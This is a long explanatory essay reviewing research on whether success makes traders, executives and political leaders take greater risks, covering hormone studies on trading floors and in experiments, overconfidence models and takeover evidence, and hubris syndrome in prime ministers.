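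Coates and Gurnell (2017), in *Combining field work and laboratory work in the study of financial risk-taking*, set out the proposal as a chain of causes:

1. A rising market gives traders unusually large profits.
2. The profits raise their testosterone.
3. The testosterone makes them more confident and more willing to take risks.
4. They take larger positions, which means that they stake more money on prices moving in a particular direction.
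5. While the market keeps rising, larger positions bring larger profits, and the cycle repeats.
6. Testosterone eventually passes the level at which it helps. Traders then make ever larger bets on ever worse terms, until they lose more than they made during the winning streak.

A trader can suffer the final loss even if his judgement never gets worse, because his position has grown. Suppose a trader starts with a position of £10 million in a market that rises by 1% a month, and increases the position by 10% after each profitable month. After a year he has earned about £2.1 million and his position is £31 million. If the market then falls by 10%, he loses £3.1 million. If he had kept his position at £10 million, he would have earned £1.2 million and lost £1 million. The important questions are therefore whether profits make traders increase their positions, and whether testosterone is the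 reason.

### On a London trading floor

*Endogenous steroids and financial risk taking on a London trading floor* (Coates and Herbert, 2008) followed 17 male traders for eight business days. The men gave saliva samples and recorded their profits and losses at 11 a.m. and 4 p.m., before and after most of the day's trading. Their trades ranged from £100,000 to £500 million, according to *Testosterone-fuelled traders make higher profits* (Yong, 2008).

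Traders tended to make more money on days when their morning testosterone was higher than usual. Their testosterone was also higher on days when they beat their average daily profit for the previous month. During one trader's six-day winning streak, his profits reached twice their historical average and his testosterone rose by 76%.

Coates and Gurnell argue that because the high testosterone came before the profits, it can be said to predict them, but this doesn't show that it caused them. A trader with a good strategy might profit on Monday, have raised testosterone on Tuesday morning as a result, and profit again on Tuesday because the strategy still works. Coates and Herbert did rule out some other explanations. The traders' testosterone peaked on different days, so a movement of the whole market can't explain the pattern, and the traders reported no important personal news in daily questionnaires.

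The study therefore tested whether testosterone and profit go together, which the chain requires. It did not test whether testosterone made the men more willing to take risks, and Coates and Herbert mention a shift in risk preferences only as a possibility if hormone levels stayed high. It also could not test the crash, because the market was unusually calm that week. University of Cambridge's *Research provides insight into irrational decision making during crashes and bubbles* adds that a greater appetite for risk improves results only for traders who can expect to make money on average. Other traders lose more when they take larger positions.

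Coates and Herbert had expected losses to raise the traders' cortisol, a stress hormone, but they found no large effect, possibly because the firm's controls kept losses too small. Cortisol instead rose with uncertainty. The variability of a trader's profits and losses accounted for 47% of the variation in cortisol between traders. Volatility in the German bond market, in which all the men were trading, accounted for 86% of the day-to-day variation in the floor's average cortisol, though that figure rests on only eight daily averages.

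### Testosterone in experimental markets

Researchers have to give people testosterone to find out whether it changes how they trade. In *Cortisol and testosterone increase financial risk taking and may destabilize markets* (2015), Cueva, Roberts and colleagues gave young men three 10-gram doses of a 1% testosterone gel over 48 hours. An hour after the last dose, the men divided real money between two simulated stocks over 80 rounds. Each man did this once with testosterone and once with a placebo, a week apart. The analysis covered 36 men.

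With testosterone, the men invested 46% more in stocks while their prices were swinging widely, but about the same amount as before in stocks with steadier prices. The result was only just statistically significant (P = 0.046). The hormone also made the men expect larger price rises, and its effect on investment was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for these expectations. Testosterone may therefore have made them more optimistic about the market rather than more tolerant of risk.

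In a separate experiment, Cueva and colleagues measured the natural hormone levels of 142 men and women who traded with one another in groups of about ten. Testosterone did not significantly predict how much they traded or earned. This seems to conflict with the trading-floor results, but Coates and Herbert compared each trader with himself on other days, while Cueva and colleagues compared different people on a single afternoon.

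Nadler, Jiao and colleagues (2018), in *The Bull of Wall Street*, tested whether testosterone could produce a price bubble. They divided 140 men into 17 markets and gave every trader in ten of them testosterone gel in the evening and every trader in the other seven a placebo. By noon the next day, when trading began, testosterone in the treated men's blood had risen by 63%.

The men traded shares that paid either 0 or 18 cents, with equal probability, after each of 12 periods. A share was therefore worth 9 cents for each remaining period, starting at 108 cents and falling to nothing. The men had a table showing this value at every stage. They played three rounds, each of which started again at 108 cents.

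Prices rose above the true value by more than twice as much in the testosterone markets as in the placebo markets, and the bubbles lasted longer. The treated men did not trade more often, but they offered more for each share. In the first round, when a share was worth 58.5 cents on average, they bid an average of 78 cents, while the men on placebo bid 53. They also bid about 22 cents more after the price had gone up in the first round, and about 40 cents more in the second, whereas the placebo group hardly reacted. This is positive feedback of the kind Coates proposed, although it was driven by rising prices rather than by the men's own wins.

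Everyone in a market received the same gel and affected the same prices, so the experiment effectively compares ten markets with seven, a small sample. The bubbles also shrank as the men gained experience, and by the third round the difference in average bids was no longer significant.

Neither experiment found that testosterone made men more confident of their own performance, which is a necessary step in Coates's causal chain. In Nadler's experiment, the men given testosterone were, if anything, slightly less confident before trading began.

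### A trial with a thousand men

The trial by Dreber and colleagues is also by far the strongest test of whether a surge of testosterone makes men take more financial risk. It used a single 11-milligram dose, and the researchers published their planned analyses before looking at the data. Besides willingness to compete, on which they found no clear effect, they measured risk aversion, loss aversion, and generosity, trust and fairness in games with money. They found no effect in any of their nine main tests.

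The trial had usable data on risk aversion from 954 men. Those given testosterone were roughly 0.08 standard deviations less risk-averse, a difference that chance could easily produce (P = 0.21). The trial gives strong evidence against any effect larger than 0.26 standard deviations. When the men rated their own willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10, testosterone again made no detectable difference. Men with naturally high testosterone were no more inclined to take risks than other men.

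Dreber and colleagues list Cueva and colleagues' finding among those their trial failed to reproduce. Small studies tend to exaggerate effects. With 36 men tested twice, the average change must be at least about a third of the standard deviation of the individual changes to reach statistical significance. If the true effect is smaller, a study of this size will detect it only when chance inflates the estimate. The earlier experiments that reported significant effects of testosterone on economic choices had between 24 and 118 participants, and many had no analysis plan fixed in advance.

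However, the trial had no market in it, so it did not test whether testosterone makes men expect prices to rise, which is how the hormone seemed to work in Cueva's experiment and may have worked in Nadler's. Dreber's participants also made their choices sooner, half an hour after a single dose, while Nadler's traded about 16 hours after theirs. Dreber and colleagues cite a trial of longer exposure, in which four weeks of testosterone did not change the economic choices of menopausal women.

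The trial makes it unlikely that a brief surge of testosterone makes men much more willing to take risks. The idea that testosterone inflates bubbles by making traders too optimistic has not been ruled out, mainly because nobody has tested it on a similar scale. The doses in Nadler's and Dreber's experiments raised testosterone about as much as it rose in the trader with the six-day streak, and far more than a typical win does.

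### Cortisol when markets fall

Coates and Gurnell propose that cortisol has the opposite effect. Volatility usually rises when prices fall, and if it keeps traders' cortisol high for long enough, they may become too cautious to buy even at low prices, which would make the fall worse.

In *Cortisol shifts financial risk preferences* (2014), Kandasamy, Hardy and colleagues tested this by reproducing the rise in cortisol seen on the London trading floor. They recruited 20 men and 16 women, and gave some of them only a placebo to check whether people changed with practice. The rest took hydrocortisone, the drug form of cortisol, three times a day for eight days, and placebo tablets for another eight. The hydrocortisone raised their cortisol by 69%, compared with 68% in the traders. The participants then chose between lotteries for real money.

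In the researchers' model, a prize of *x* pounds is worth *x*^*r* to the person who wins it, and a lower *r* means greater aversion to risk. A 50% chance of winning £100 is then worth as much as a certain payment of

100 × 0.5^(1/*r*) pounds.

With the placebo, *r* was 0.50, so the participants would have accepted £25 instead of the gamble. After eight days of hydrocortisone, *r* was 0.35 and they would have accepted £14. A single dose briefly raised cortisol by 235% but had no significant effect.

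Cueva and colleagues found that a single dose had the opposite effect. An hour after taking 100 milligrams of hydrocortisone, 29 men invested 70% more in the riskier stocks than after a placebo. *Do stress hormones influence choice?*, a systematic review of drug experiments, describes several in which cortisol or similar drugs increased risk-taking, others in which they had no effect, and one in which they reduced it. Most of these experiments used single doses, so they do not contradict the finding that cortisol makes people cautious after a week or more. But that finding comes from one small study and should be tested in a trial as large as Dreber's.

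If the finding is right, a trader who kept increasing his positions during a winning streak might eventually become more cautious, because larger positions make his results vary more and cortisol rises with that variation. Nobody has followed traders for long enough to see whether this happens.

### The house money effect

People may also take more risk after a win because of how they think about the money. In experiments with real money, *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even* (Thaler and Johnson, 1990) found that people were more willing to gamble when they were already ahead. The paper called this the house money effect, because a winning gambler seems to be playing with money that belongs to the casino, or "house". Someone who wins £30 and then loses £10 may think of it as winning only £20, which hurts less than losing £10 of their own. *Why are gainers more risk seeking*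 (Peng, Miao and Xiao, 2013) likewise proposes that people place a low psychological value on money they won by gambling earlier.

After a loss, most of Thaler and Johnson's participants became more cautious. But many were attracted to gambles that offered a chance to win back everything they had lost. Thaler and Johnson called this the break-even effect.

Later researchers often used the term "house money" for any easy money, including the fee for turning up to an experiment. *Windfall Gains and House Money* separates windfalls from gains made in earlier gambles. It reports that windfalls consistently make people more tolerant of risk, while gambling gains do so far less consistently. Only the gambling gains resemble a trader's profits, so winning may increase traders' risk-taking less than the older experiments suggest.

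Evidence from real betting gives more support to the idea that winning increases risk-taking. *How Do Prior Gains and Losses Affect Subsequent Risk Taking?* used records of individual horse-race bets and found that bettors took more risk after gains, mostly with the money they had won, and less after losses. The paper notes that some earlier studies found more risk-taking after gains and others found less. Unlike traders at a bank, horse-race bettors also stake their own money and answer to nobody.

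Coates and Gurnell cite several studies of brokerage data suggesting that investors became more risk-averse during and after the 2008 financial crisis. This fits their account of cortisol, but it fits equally well with investors playing safe after a loss. It also doesn't show what investors do after gains, which the upward half of the loop depends on.

The house money effect and the testosterone explanation both predict larger bets after a win, but they differ on what should end the extra risk-taking. Under the house money effect, it should end once a gambler has lost his winnings, because he was willing to risk only those. A rise in testosterone does not depend on how much of the winnings remain. Researchers could separate the two explanations by moving traders' profits out of reach at the end of each day. The extra risk-taking should then shrink if the house money effect is responsible,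 but continue if testosterone is.

### Which links hold

Larger positions, by simple arithmetic, bring larger profits in a rising market and larger losses in a crash. Profit plausibly raises testosterone, but probably only a little. The traders' testosterone was higher on profitable days, but when researchers rigged contests, winning raised it very little. The claim that testosterone increases the appetite for risk has the weakest support, since the best trial found no effect.

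Profits could still lead traders to take larger positions without that link. The house money effect could sustain this pattern for a while, as could investors' tendency to learn too much from their own success. Either way, traders at banks and trading firms work within fixed risk limits set by their employers, so their positions can grow only up to those limits, however much risk they would like to take.

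## How success makes executives overconfident

Success can also lead people to take bigger risks without any hormonal effect, if they learn the wrong lesson from it. One way this happens is self-attribution bias, for which Malmendier and Tate (2004), in *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, give a standard explanation from psychology. People expect their actions to succeed, so they attribute successes to what they did and failures to chance. Someone whose results are half good and half bad purely by luck will then count the good half as evidence of skill and discount the rest.

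### A model of biased learning

Simon Gervais and Terrance Odean turned this idea into a mathematical model in *Learning to Be Overconfident* (2001). They had stock traders in mind, but the reasoning applies to anyone who is unsure of their own ability. In the model, a person is either able, with a success rate of *H*, or not, with a lower success rate of *L*. The person starts with a probability *p* of being able and revises it after each result. After *s* successes and *f* failures, the odds of being able are

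[*p* / (1 − *p*)] × (*γH* / *L*)^*s* × [(1 − *H*) / (1 − *L*)]^*f*.

The factor *γ* (gamma) measures the bias. When *γ* is 1, the formula is Bayes' rule, the correct way to learn from evidence. When *γ* is above 1, the person gives each success too much weight but still learns correctly from failures.

Suppose able people succeed 60% of the time and others 40%, and the person starts with even odds of being able. Without bias, each success multiplies those odds by 1.5 and each failure divides them by 1.5. Three successes then give odds of about 3.4 to 1, or a 77% probability of being able. A bias factor of 1.5 raises the multiplier for each success to 2.25, so the same three successes give a probability of 92%.

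Gervais and Odean found that overconfidence tends to rise early in a career, as people start to have successes they can misread, and then fall, as they gather enough results to usually judge their ability accurately. In one example, an able person who succeeds exactly 60% of the time is about 27 percentage points too sure of their ability after ten attempts, 12 points after 25 and 2 points after 50.

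How strongly a person who lacks ability believes they have it depends on the size of the bias. The table shows how strong that belief would be for someone who succeeds exactly 40% of the time.

| Attempts | No bias | Factor of 1.1 | Factor of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | 39% | 69% |
| 25 | 12% | 25% | 88% |
| 50 | 2% | 10% | 98% |
| 100 | under 0.1% | 1% | over 99.9% |

With a factor of 1.1, the gap between the biased and the correct belief grows to about 14 points and then closes. With a factor of 1.5, one success cancels out two failures, so a person who fails three times in five still becomes surer with experience. In this example, experience eventually corrects the belief if the factor is below about 1.22, but above that the belief keeps getting stronger.

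Even this overconfidence has a limit. A person who is completely convinced of their ability expects to succeed 60% of the time when the true rate is 40%, and further success cannot raise that estimate. Real people may not have such a limit, since they can always imagine being more gifted than they had thought.

The number of results matters more for executives than for traders. A trader may see 25 results in a week, while a chief executive may make only a handful of large acquisitions in a career. Doukas and Petmezas, in *Acquisitions, Overconfident Managers and Self-Attribution Bias*, add that the results of corporate decisions arrive late and are hard to interpret. A chief executive may therefore leave office while still becoming more overconfident.

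### Which results people count

People can also become overconfident by not counting their failures. Many investors sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen, a habit called the disposition effect. *Disposed to Be Overconfident* (Gödker, Jin and Odean, 2021) found in experiments that investors judged their ability by their gains and losses on shares they had sold, rather than by how their whole portfolio had done.

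Suppose an investor owns ten shares, five up and five down, and sells four of the winners and one of the losers. The portfolio gives no evidence of skill, but the sales look like four successes and one failure. In the example above, that record would raise the investor's belief in their own ability from 50% to 77%, even if they weighed each result without bias.

Gödker, Odean and Smeets (2026) found the same pattern outside the laboratory, where customers of a Dutch bank who more often sold at a gain were overconfident about their investing ability. This correlation may exist because confident people trade differently. But in the experiments, biased learning also led participants to take more risk, a necessary step in a feedback loop.

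Financial analysts have less control over the record of their performance, because companies publish the earnings that the analysts tried to predict. Gilles Hilary and Lior Menzly (2006), in *Does Past Success Lead Analysts to Become Overconfident?*, studied analysts who had been more accurate than the median over the previous four quarters. Their next forecasts tended to be less accurate and further from the consensus. Overconfidence would explain why they moved away from the consensus, while luck running out could explain only some of the lost accuracy.

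### First takeovers and later ones

Economists have looked for the same effect in executives by comparing their first takeovers with their later ones. They usually judge a takeover by the change in the buyer's share price around the announcement, minus the change in the market. If the buyer's shares rise by 3% while the market rises by 2%, investors seem to think the deal has made the buyer 1% more valuable.

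Billett and Qian (2008), in *Are Overconfident CEOs Born or Made?*, traced the acquisitions of individual chief executives. The deals involved publicly traded companies between 1980 and 2002, according to Newswise's *Researchers Link Questionable Mergers to CEO Arrogance*. On average, an executive's first deal left the buyer's value unchanged, while later deals reduced it by 1.5%. Executives were more likely to buy again if their earlier acquisitions had done well, but a good record did not protect shareholders from losses on the next deal.

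Billett and Qian also found that executives bought more of their company's shares with their own money, net of sales, before later deals than before first ones. An executive who knowingly overpaid in order to run a bigger company would have little reason to do this, so these executives seem to have believed in their deals. Performance after the acquisitions was mixed, and Billett and Qian think it was probably a matter of chance. If so, one executive in eight would have three successes in a row through luck alone.

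Doukas and Petmezas studied 5,334 acquisitions of private companies by listed British companies between 1980 and 2004. They classed a company as a frequent acquirer if it completed at least five deals within three years. Frequent acquirers' first deals raised their value by 1.72% over five days. The gain was 0.79% for second deals, 0.69% for third deals and 0.49% for fifth and later deals.

Even the late deals were profitable by this measure, so the British evidence shows shrinking gains rather than losses. The timing also fits self-attribution poorly, because about three-quarters of the fall came between the first deal and the second. We would expect a more gradual decline, since in the example with a bias factor of 1.5, the first success accounts for only about 40% of the rise in belief over four successes. Doukas and Petmezas also could not check whether the same chief executive had made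 all of a company's deals, though they expected few to leave within three years.

### Other reasons for the decline

Some of the decline could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one. Suppose half of all deals gain 3% and half lose 1%, purely by chance, and a company keeps buying only if its first deal succeeds. Every frequent acquirer will then have gained 3% on its first deal, and its later deals will average 1%, even though nobody has become overconfident. The British figures show the same sharp drop after the first deal, and frequent acquirers' first deals did better than other buyers' deals, which averaged 1.34%. However, Doukas and Petmezas tested whether this kind of self-selection explained their results and reported that it did not.

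Later deals should be worth less even to a buyer with perfect judgement, who would start with the best target and work down the list. This could explain the British results. It fits the American ones less well, because such a buyer, if acting for shareholders, would stop before the deals began to lose money. Doukas and Petmezas acknowledge that a company that buys several others in quick succession may also struggle to absorb them.

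Another difficulty is that investors can often see a deal coming. If they think there is a 75% chance that a company will make an acquisition that adds 2% to its value, the share price will already include 1.5%, and the announcement will add only 0.5%. Investors presumably expect more deals from a company that has already made several, so the announcement effect could shrink even if its deals were just as good. *Revisiting Acquirer Returns* shows that this problem is serious, because public information alone was enough to predict American companies' acquisitions reasonably well up to five years ahead.

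Investors' anticipation of deals can shrink an average gain towards zero, but it should not turn a gain into a loss. Anticipation therefore explains the British results better than the American ones, where it may even have hidden part of the losses. Billett and Qian did find that share prices reflected expectations of future deals.

### Born overconfident or made so

All this evidence of overconfidence comes from the deals themselves. Malmendier and Tate measured overconfidence separately, using the stock options that companies give their chief executives. An option lets its owner buy shares at a fixed price until a certain date. Chief executives' jobs and wealth already depend on the company, so a cautious chief executive should use the options well before they expire, once the shares have risen enough, and spread the money over other investments. Malmendier and Tate classed chief executives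 as overconfident if they held options until the final year.

Among large American companies between 1980 and 1994, the overconfident chief executives made more acquisitions, especially of businesses in unrelated industries, and investors reacted worse to their bids. They did not seem to be keeping their options because of inside knowledge, since on average they would have made more money by exercising them earlier. Malmendier and Tate also classified chief executives by whether the business press called them "confident" and "optimistic" or "cautious" and "frugal", and got similar results.

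Malmendier and Tate found that overconfident executives spread their acquisitions evenly over their time in the job. This counts against the idea that success in office creates the overconfidence, because we would then expect more deals in the later years. Malmendier and Tate concluded that overconfidence was a lasting trait. Earlier successes might still have produced that trait before the executive reached the top.

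Companies may also choose overconfident people as leaders. Using a similar measure based on options, Banerjee, Dai and colleagues found in *Executive Confidence and New CEO Selection* (2014) that overconfident senior executives were more likely to become chief executive. This can distort comparisons between first and later deals, because the people who make many deals may have been overconfident from the start. Later deals would then be worse on average even if nobody's confidence had changed. Comparing the first and later deals of the same frequent acquirers, as Doukas and Petmezas did, avoids this problem but again leaves regression to the mean as a possible explanation.

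How long executives hold their stock options is also an imperfect measure of overconfidence. Doukas and Petmezas object that an executive may be confident about the company's future without being confident about a particular merger. In *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, Kaplan, Sørensen and Zakolyukina (2021) compared the measure with detailed assessments of chief executives' personalities. Those who held their options for a long time had several traits associated with overconfidence, but they also had traits associated with lower ability. Some of the bad acquisitions that researchers blame on overconfidence may therefore be due to lower ability instead.

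### After winning an award

Awards are a better way to see whether success changes an executive, because researchers know when the success happened. For *Superstar CEOs*, Malmendier and Tate (2008) compiled a list of awards that American magazines and other organisations gave to chief executives between 1975 and 2002, such as a place on *Business Week*'s list of best managers.

Judges choose winners after exceptionally good years, so some decline afterwards is almost certain. The supposed jinx on athletes who appear on the cover of *Sports Illustrated* has the same explanation. To allow for this expected decline, Malmendier and Tate estimated each chief executive's chance of winning from the company's size, valuation, industry and past share returns, and the executive's age, sex and time in the job. They then compared each winner with the non-winner who had the most similar chance at the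 time.

Over the next three years, the winners' shares did 15% to 26% worse than those of the matched non-winners, depending on the method. The return on assets of the winners' companies, which is profit as a share of everything a company owns, also fell by four percentage points. It fell by a little less than half as much at the matched companies, though chance could explain that difference.

The matching makes simple regression to the mean an unlikely explanation for the share returns, but it can't rule out that judges responded to something the researchers did not measure. If the judges favoured fashionable companies whose shares were already overpriced, for example, those shares would have done badly even if the executive had not changed.

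Malmendier and Tate attribute the decline to power and distraction rather than overconfidence. The winners' pay rose, they were more likely to manage their reported earnings, and executives with more awards wrote more books and joined more outside boards. Award winners also had lower golf handicaps, which suggests they played more golf. The study does not show whether awards change what executives want or only let them get what they already wanted.

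These effects were strongest in companies where shareholders had weak rights. By contrast, Doukas and Petmezas found that the fall between first and later acquisitions was about the same in companies with strong and weak boards. But they judged a board only by whether it had between four and twelve members, which is a crude measure of how well it supervises executives.

In the award study, success brought executives more pay and status but made their companies perform worse, which is the opposite of a winner effect in performance. Such a loop could continue only while boards and investors rewarded past success more than they punished current failure.

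### How overconfidence wins takeovers

Overconfidence can still help an executive outbid rivals. In Malmendier and Tate's model of a takeover auction, bidders raise their offers until only one is left. Suppose a target is worth £55 million to a buyer, including the real benefits of combining the companies, but the buyer's chief executive imagines a further £20 million of benefits. He will bid up to £75 million in cash. If the last rival drops out at £60 million, he wins at that price and his shareholders lose £5 million.

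An executive who counts an acquisition as a success will enter the next auction with more confidence and be even harder to outbid. This makes him likely to win more auctions, though not necessarily to make more money from them. Sometimes he may do both. *When Overconfident CEOs Deliver Higher Returns* (2026) argues that overconfident chief executives can do better than others during acquisition waves, when many companies are buying at once.

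In the model, overconfidence can also discourage acquisitions. A chief executive who overvalues his own company will not want to pay with its shares, because he thinks the market price is too low. Suppose the market correctly values a company at £100 million, but its chief executive values it at £130 million. He wants to buy a target worth £50 million. The merger would destroy £5 million of value, but he expects it to create £15 million.

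If he pays in new shares, the target's owners will ask for about 34% of the merged company, which would really be worth £145 million. He thinks it would be worth £195 million, with his own shareholders' stake worth about £128 million. He abandons the deal because he thinks their current stake is worth £130 million. If he valued his company at only £110 million, he would go ahead.

More overconfidence can therefore lead to fewer takeovers when an executive has to pay in shares. With £50 million in cash, the same executive would go ahead at either valuation and lose the £5 million. Malmendier and Tate found that the link between overconfidence and acquisitions was strongest in companies with plenty of cash or room to borrow, and a run of good years can increase a company's cash as well as its executives' confidence.

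## Hubris syndrome in political leaders

Researchers can check an executive's judgement against share prices, but they have no comparable measure for political leaders. Owen and Davidson therefore used historical records of a century of American presidents and British prime ministers for their 2009 paper in *Brain*.

### The 14 symptoms

Nine of the symptoms overlap with personality disorders that psychiatrists already recognised. Russell (2011), in *Psychiatry and politicians*, sets out the full list, which falls into three groups:

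- Seven symptoms overlap with narcissistic personality disorder. The leader sees the world as a place to win glory through power, acts mainly to improve their image, cares too much about presentation, speaks with messianic zeal, has excessive self-confidence, shows contempt for others, and feels accountable only to history or God.
- Two overlap with antisocial or histrionic personality disorder. The leader loses contact with reality, and governs incompetently because they neglect the details of policy.
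- Five belong to no other disorder. The leader identifies with the nation or organisation, uses the royal "we", is certain that history or God will vindicate them, acts restlessly and impulsively, and lets a sense of moral rightness override questions of practicality and cost.

A diagnosis requires at least three symptoms, including one from the last group. The symptoms must follow a period in power, but Owen and Davidson set no exact number of years. A history of major depressive illness rules out the diagnosis. In an interview with The Psychologist, Owen said the syndrome occurs only in people who have no mental illness and whose personalities could previously have passed as normal.

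This rule is loose, because 280 different sets of three symptoms satisfy it, and two leaders can both qualify without sharing a symptom. The symptoms also overlap. Selten counts 12 of the 14 as forms of grandiosity, so a leader with one very strong trait could easily reach the threshold.

### Who had it

Owen and Davidson judged that four British prime ministers had the syndrome: David Lloyd George (in office 1916–1922), Neville Chamberlain (1937–1940), Margaret Thatcher (1979–1990) and Tony Blair (1997–2007). According to The Psychologist, their only definite American case was George W. Bush (2001–2009). They saw hubristic traits without the full syndrome in several others, including Franklin Roosevelt. Owen attributed some other leaders' troubles to illness or drugs. Theodore Roosevelt and Lyndon Johnson may have had bipolar disorder, Woodrow Wilson had strokes, and Anthony Eden was taking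 a mixture of amphetamine and barbiturate around the time of the Suez crisis.

Richard Nixon is harder to classify. Russell, drawing on Owen's 2008 book, presents him as one of the better-argued examples of the syndrome, with the strongest signs after his landslide re-election in 1972. But Russell also describes him as anxious, depressed and prone to misuse alcohol, and a doctor who considered that depression a major illness would have to rule out the syndrome. Nixon is not among the five leaders whom Owen and Davidson diagnosed.

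### Margaret Thatcher

Thatcher became prime minister in 1979 and won re-election in 1983 and 1987. Garrard, Rentoumi and colleagues (2013), in *Linguistic biomarkers of Hubris syndrome*, place her first signs of hubris in the celebrations of Britain's victory in the 1982 Falklands War. The signs then subsided, possibly because of the influence of her deputy, William Whitelaw. Whitelaw resigned in January 1988, and Owen and Davidson date the syndrome from that year.

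In 1989 Margaret Thatcher told her party's conference that her government had been "the pioneers of world revolution", and she announced the birth of her first grandchild with the words "We have become a grandmother". On 30 October 1990 she rejected plans for closer European union by shouting "No! No! No!" in the House of Commons. David Owen, who was watching from the opposition benches, later described this as the emergence of full-blown hubris. Her cabinet was already deeply divided, and she resigned within weeks.

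Thatcher's case fits the idea that repeated victories change a leader, but some of the behaviour came before the victories. Brown and James (2025), in *The Self-Magnification of British Leaders*, describe a memorandum from August 1981, ten months before the Falklands victory, warning her that she broke every rule of good leadership. Its main author was John Hoskyns, the head of her own policy unit. The supposed date of onset also varies between 1982, 1988 and 1990, and a writer who knows how a career ended can find early signs of that ending almost anywhere in it.

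Sources also disagree about whether the syndrome fades after a leader loses power. Owen (2011), in *Speech by the Rt Hon Lord Owen*, held that it tends to, while Selten cites anecdotal evidence that a lack of self-criticism often persists. According to Hansard Society's *Parliament Matters podcast E109 transcript*, Thatcher wrote to her successor, John Major, that she had hoped the House of Lords would be as exciting as question time in the Commons, but it was not. She evidently missed the contest. But most of the symptoms would become harder to see even if the person had not changed, because someone without power has few chances to make reckless decisions for a country.

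### Counting words

Garrard and colleagues tried to replace such impressions with measurements. They sampled what Thatcher, Blair and Major said at Prime Minister's Questions, a regular session in parliament. Major was the comparison because he was not thought to have had the syndrome. Four of the 14 symptoms should affect a leader's choice of words, and recklessness might make their speech less predictable.

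The study measured predictability using Shannon entropy. In its simplest form, this is

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the share of a speaker's words that each word makes up. Someone who used only four words, all equally often, would score 2 bits. If one word made up half of the total, another a quarter and the other two an eighth each, the score would fall to 1.75 bits, because a listener could guess the next word more often.

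The entropy of all three prime ministers' language fluctuated, but Thatcher's and Blair's rose consistently during the periods judged hubristic. Medical Xpress' *Lady Thatcher and Tony Blair used 'hubristic language', research finds* (2013) gives as examples the end of Thatcher's term and, for Blair, the months before the invasion of Iraq. Both leaders also faced unusually difficult arguments at those times, which could make anyone's language more complex.

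The pronoun results are weaker evidence than they first appear. If power creates a royal "we", leaders should say "we" more often, relative to "I", the longer they are in office. But Garrard and colleagues found that the ratio of "we" to "I" was higher throughout Thatcher's and Blair's terms than at any point in Major's, which looks more like a lasting difference between people than a change acquired in office. Blair's use of "I" and "me" increased during his term. Thatcher and Blair, the two supposedly hubristic leaders, both used "we shall" less over time, although the news report said they used it more.

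Thatcher also had a simpler reason to say "we", because the 1981 memorandum advised her to use it rather than "I" when she spoke of the government's achievements. Brown and James think she sometimes overlearned the lesson. The study also covered only three prime ministers, so Major had a one-in-three chance of having the lowest ratio even if pronouns have nothing to do with hubris.

*The Hungarian hubris syndrome* (Magyari, Pléh and Forgács, 2022) is a better test of change over time, because two of the four prime ministers it covers served more than one term. The researchers analysed 454 replies and short interventions in the Hungarian parliament between 1998 and 2018, choosing these types of speech because politicians rarely prepare them in advance. Hungarian verbs have different endings for "I" and "we", so the researchers could count verbs as well as pronouns. The table shows the percentage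 of first-person forms that were plural.

| | Pronouns | Verbs |
|---|---|---|
| Viktor Orbán, 1998–2002 | 42% | 32% |
| Orbán, 2010–2014 | 57% | 46% |
| Orbán, 2014–2018 | 54% | 40% |
| Ferenc Gyurcsány, 2004–2006 | 23% | 30% |
| Gyurcsány, 2006–2009 | 54% | 45% |

For the two men combined, the rise from the first term to the second was statistically significant. Gyurcsány's 23% is based on only 26 pronouns, but the far more numerous verbs show the same pattern. Unbroken time in power can't explain Orbán's increase, because he had been out of office for the eight years before his second term. He also had a two-thirds majority in parliament in that term.

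Orbán's use of "we" did not increase again in his third term. For verbs it fell, but the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Magyari and colleagues interpret this as hubris remaining at its peak. If "we" is a sign of hubris, this one leader's hubris rose and then stayed near the same level through another victory.

But politicians may say "we" for reasons other than hubris. Magyari and colleagues acknowledge that people of high status generally say "we" more often. *Power through 'Us'*, a study of Australian election speeches, found that candidates who said "we" more often were more likely to win. A politician could learn this from experience, for example over eight years in opposition.

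Brown and James measured something closer to self-importance by counting how often prime ministers claimed to have personally decided government policy in their party conference speeches from 1946 to 2024. Major, the supposedly unhubristic comparison in Garrard's study, made such claims much more often than Thatcher and almost as often as Blair. The six highest scorers all came after Thatcher. Liz Truss scored highest, but she was in office for only 49 days and her score depends on a single speech.

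Blair's first conference speech, five months after he took office, was more self-referential than that of any earlier postwar prime minister. Brown and James argue that Thatcher changed what people expected of the office, so later prime ministers claimed more from the start. Their measure also has flaws. Boris Johnson scored lower than the famously modest Clement Attlee because his speeches contained so little policy that he had few decisions to claim.

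More recently, *Identifying linguistic markers of CEO hubris* (Akstinaite, Garrard and Sadler-Smith, 2022) applied machine learning to the speech of chief executives. Selten considers the results a promising sign that software can separate hubristic speakers from others. But such software learns from examples that people have already sorted, so at best it reproduces their judgement of who is hubristic, including any mistakes.

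### Experiments on power

Historical studies can't separate the effects of power from the traits of the people who obtain it, but experimenters can assign power at random. Much of the experimental research starts from a theory that Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson published in 2003. According to the theory, because powerful people have more access to rewards and less to fear from others, they pursue what they want, notice opportunities and act with less restraint, while people without power watch for threats and hold back. This would explain why hubris might fade after a leader leaves office, but the theory doesn't predict that a leader will become steadily more hubristic while their power stays the same.

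Jeremy Hogeveen, Michael Inzlicht and Sukhvinder Obhi (2014) tested whether power changes how the brain responds to other people. The Association for Psychological Science's *Power Can Literally Go to Your Head* describes how the researchers randomly assigned people to write about a time when they had power over someone, a time when someone had power over them, or what they had done the day before. Everyone then watched a video of a person squeezing a rubber ball while the researchers stimulated their brains with magnetic pulses to measure motor resonance, which is how strongly a viewer's own movement system responds to seeing someone else move.

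Motor resonance was weaker in people who had written about having power than in those who had written about being in someone else's power. Part of that gap may come from stronger resonance in the powerless group, since people have good reason to pay close attention to anyone who controls them. Responding to a squeezed ball is also very different from caring about another person's feelings. Inzlicht and Obhi wrote in the *New York Times* that a brief, random assignment to such a group cannot fundamentally alter anyone's capacity for empathy, and suggested that power reduces the motivation to use it.

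The Varsity's *Being richer makes us worse people study says* (2014) reported a recommendation to repeat the experiment with more participants. Support since then has come from related findings, not from a large repeat of the experiment. For example, *How Do Motivational States Influence Motor Resonance?* describes a study where people with more Instagram followers than accounts they followed showed weaker resonance than people with fewer. The follower counts were not assigned by experimenters, so the difference may have existed before these people became popular.

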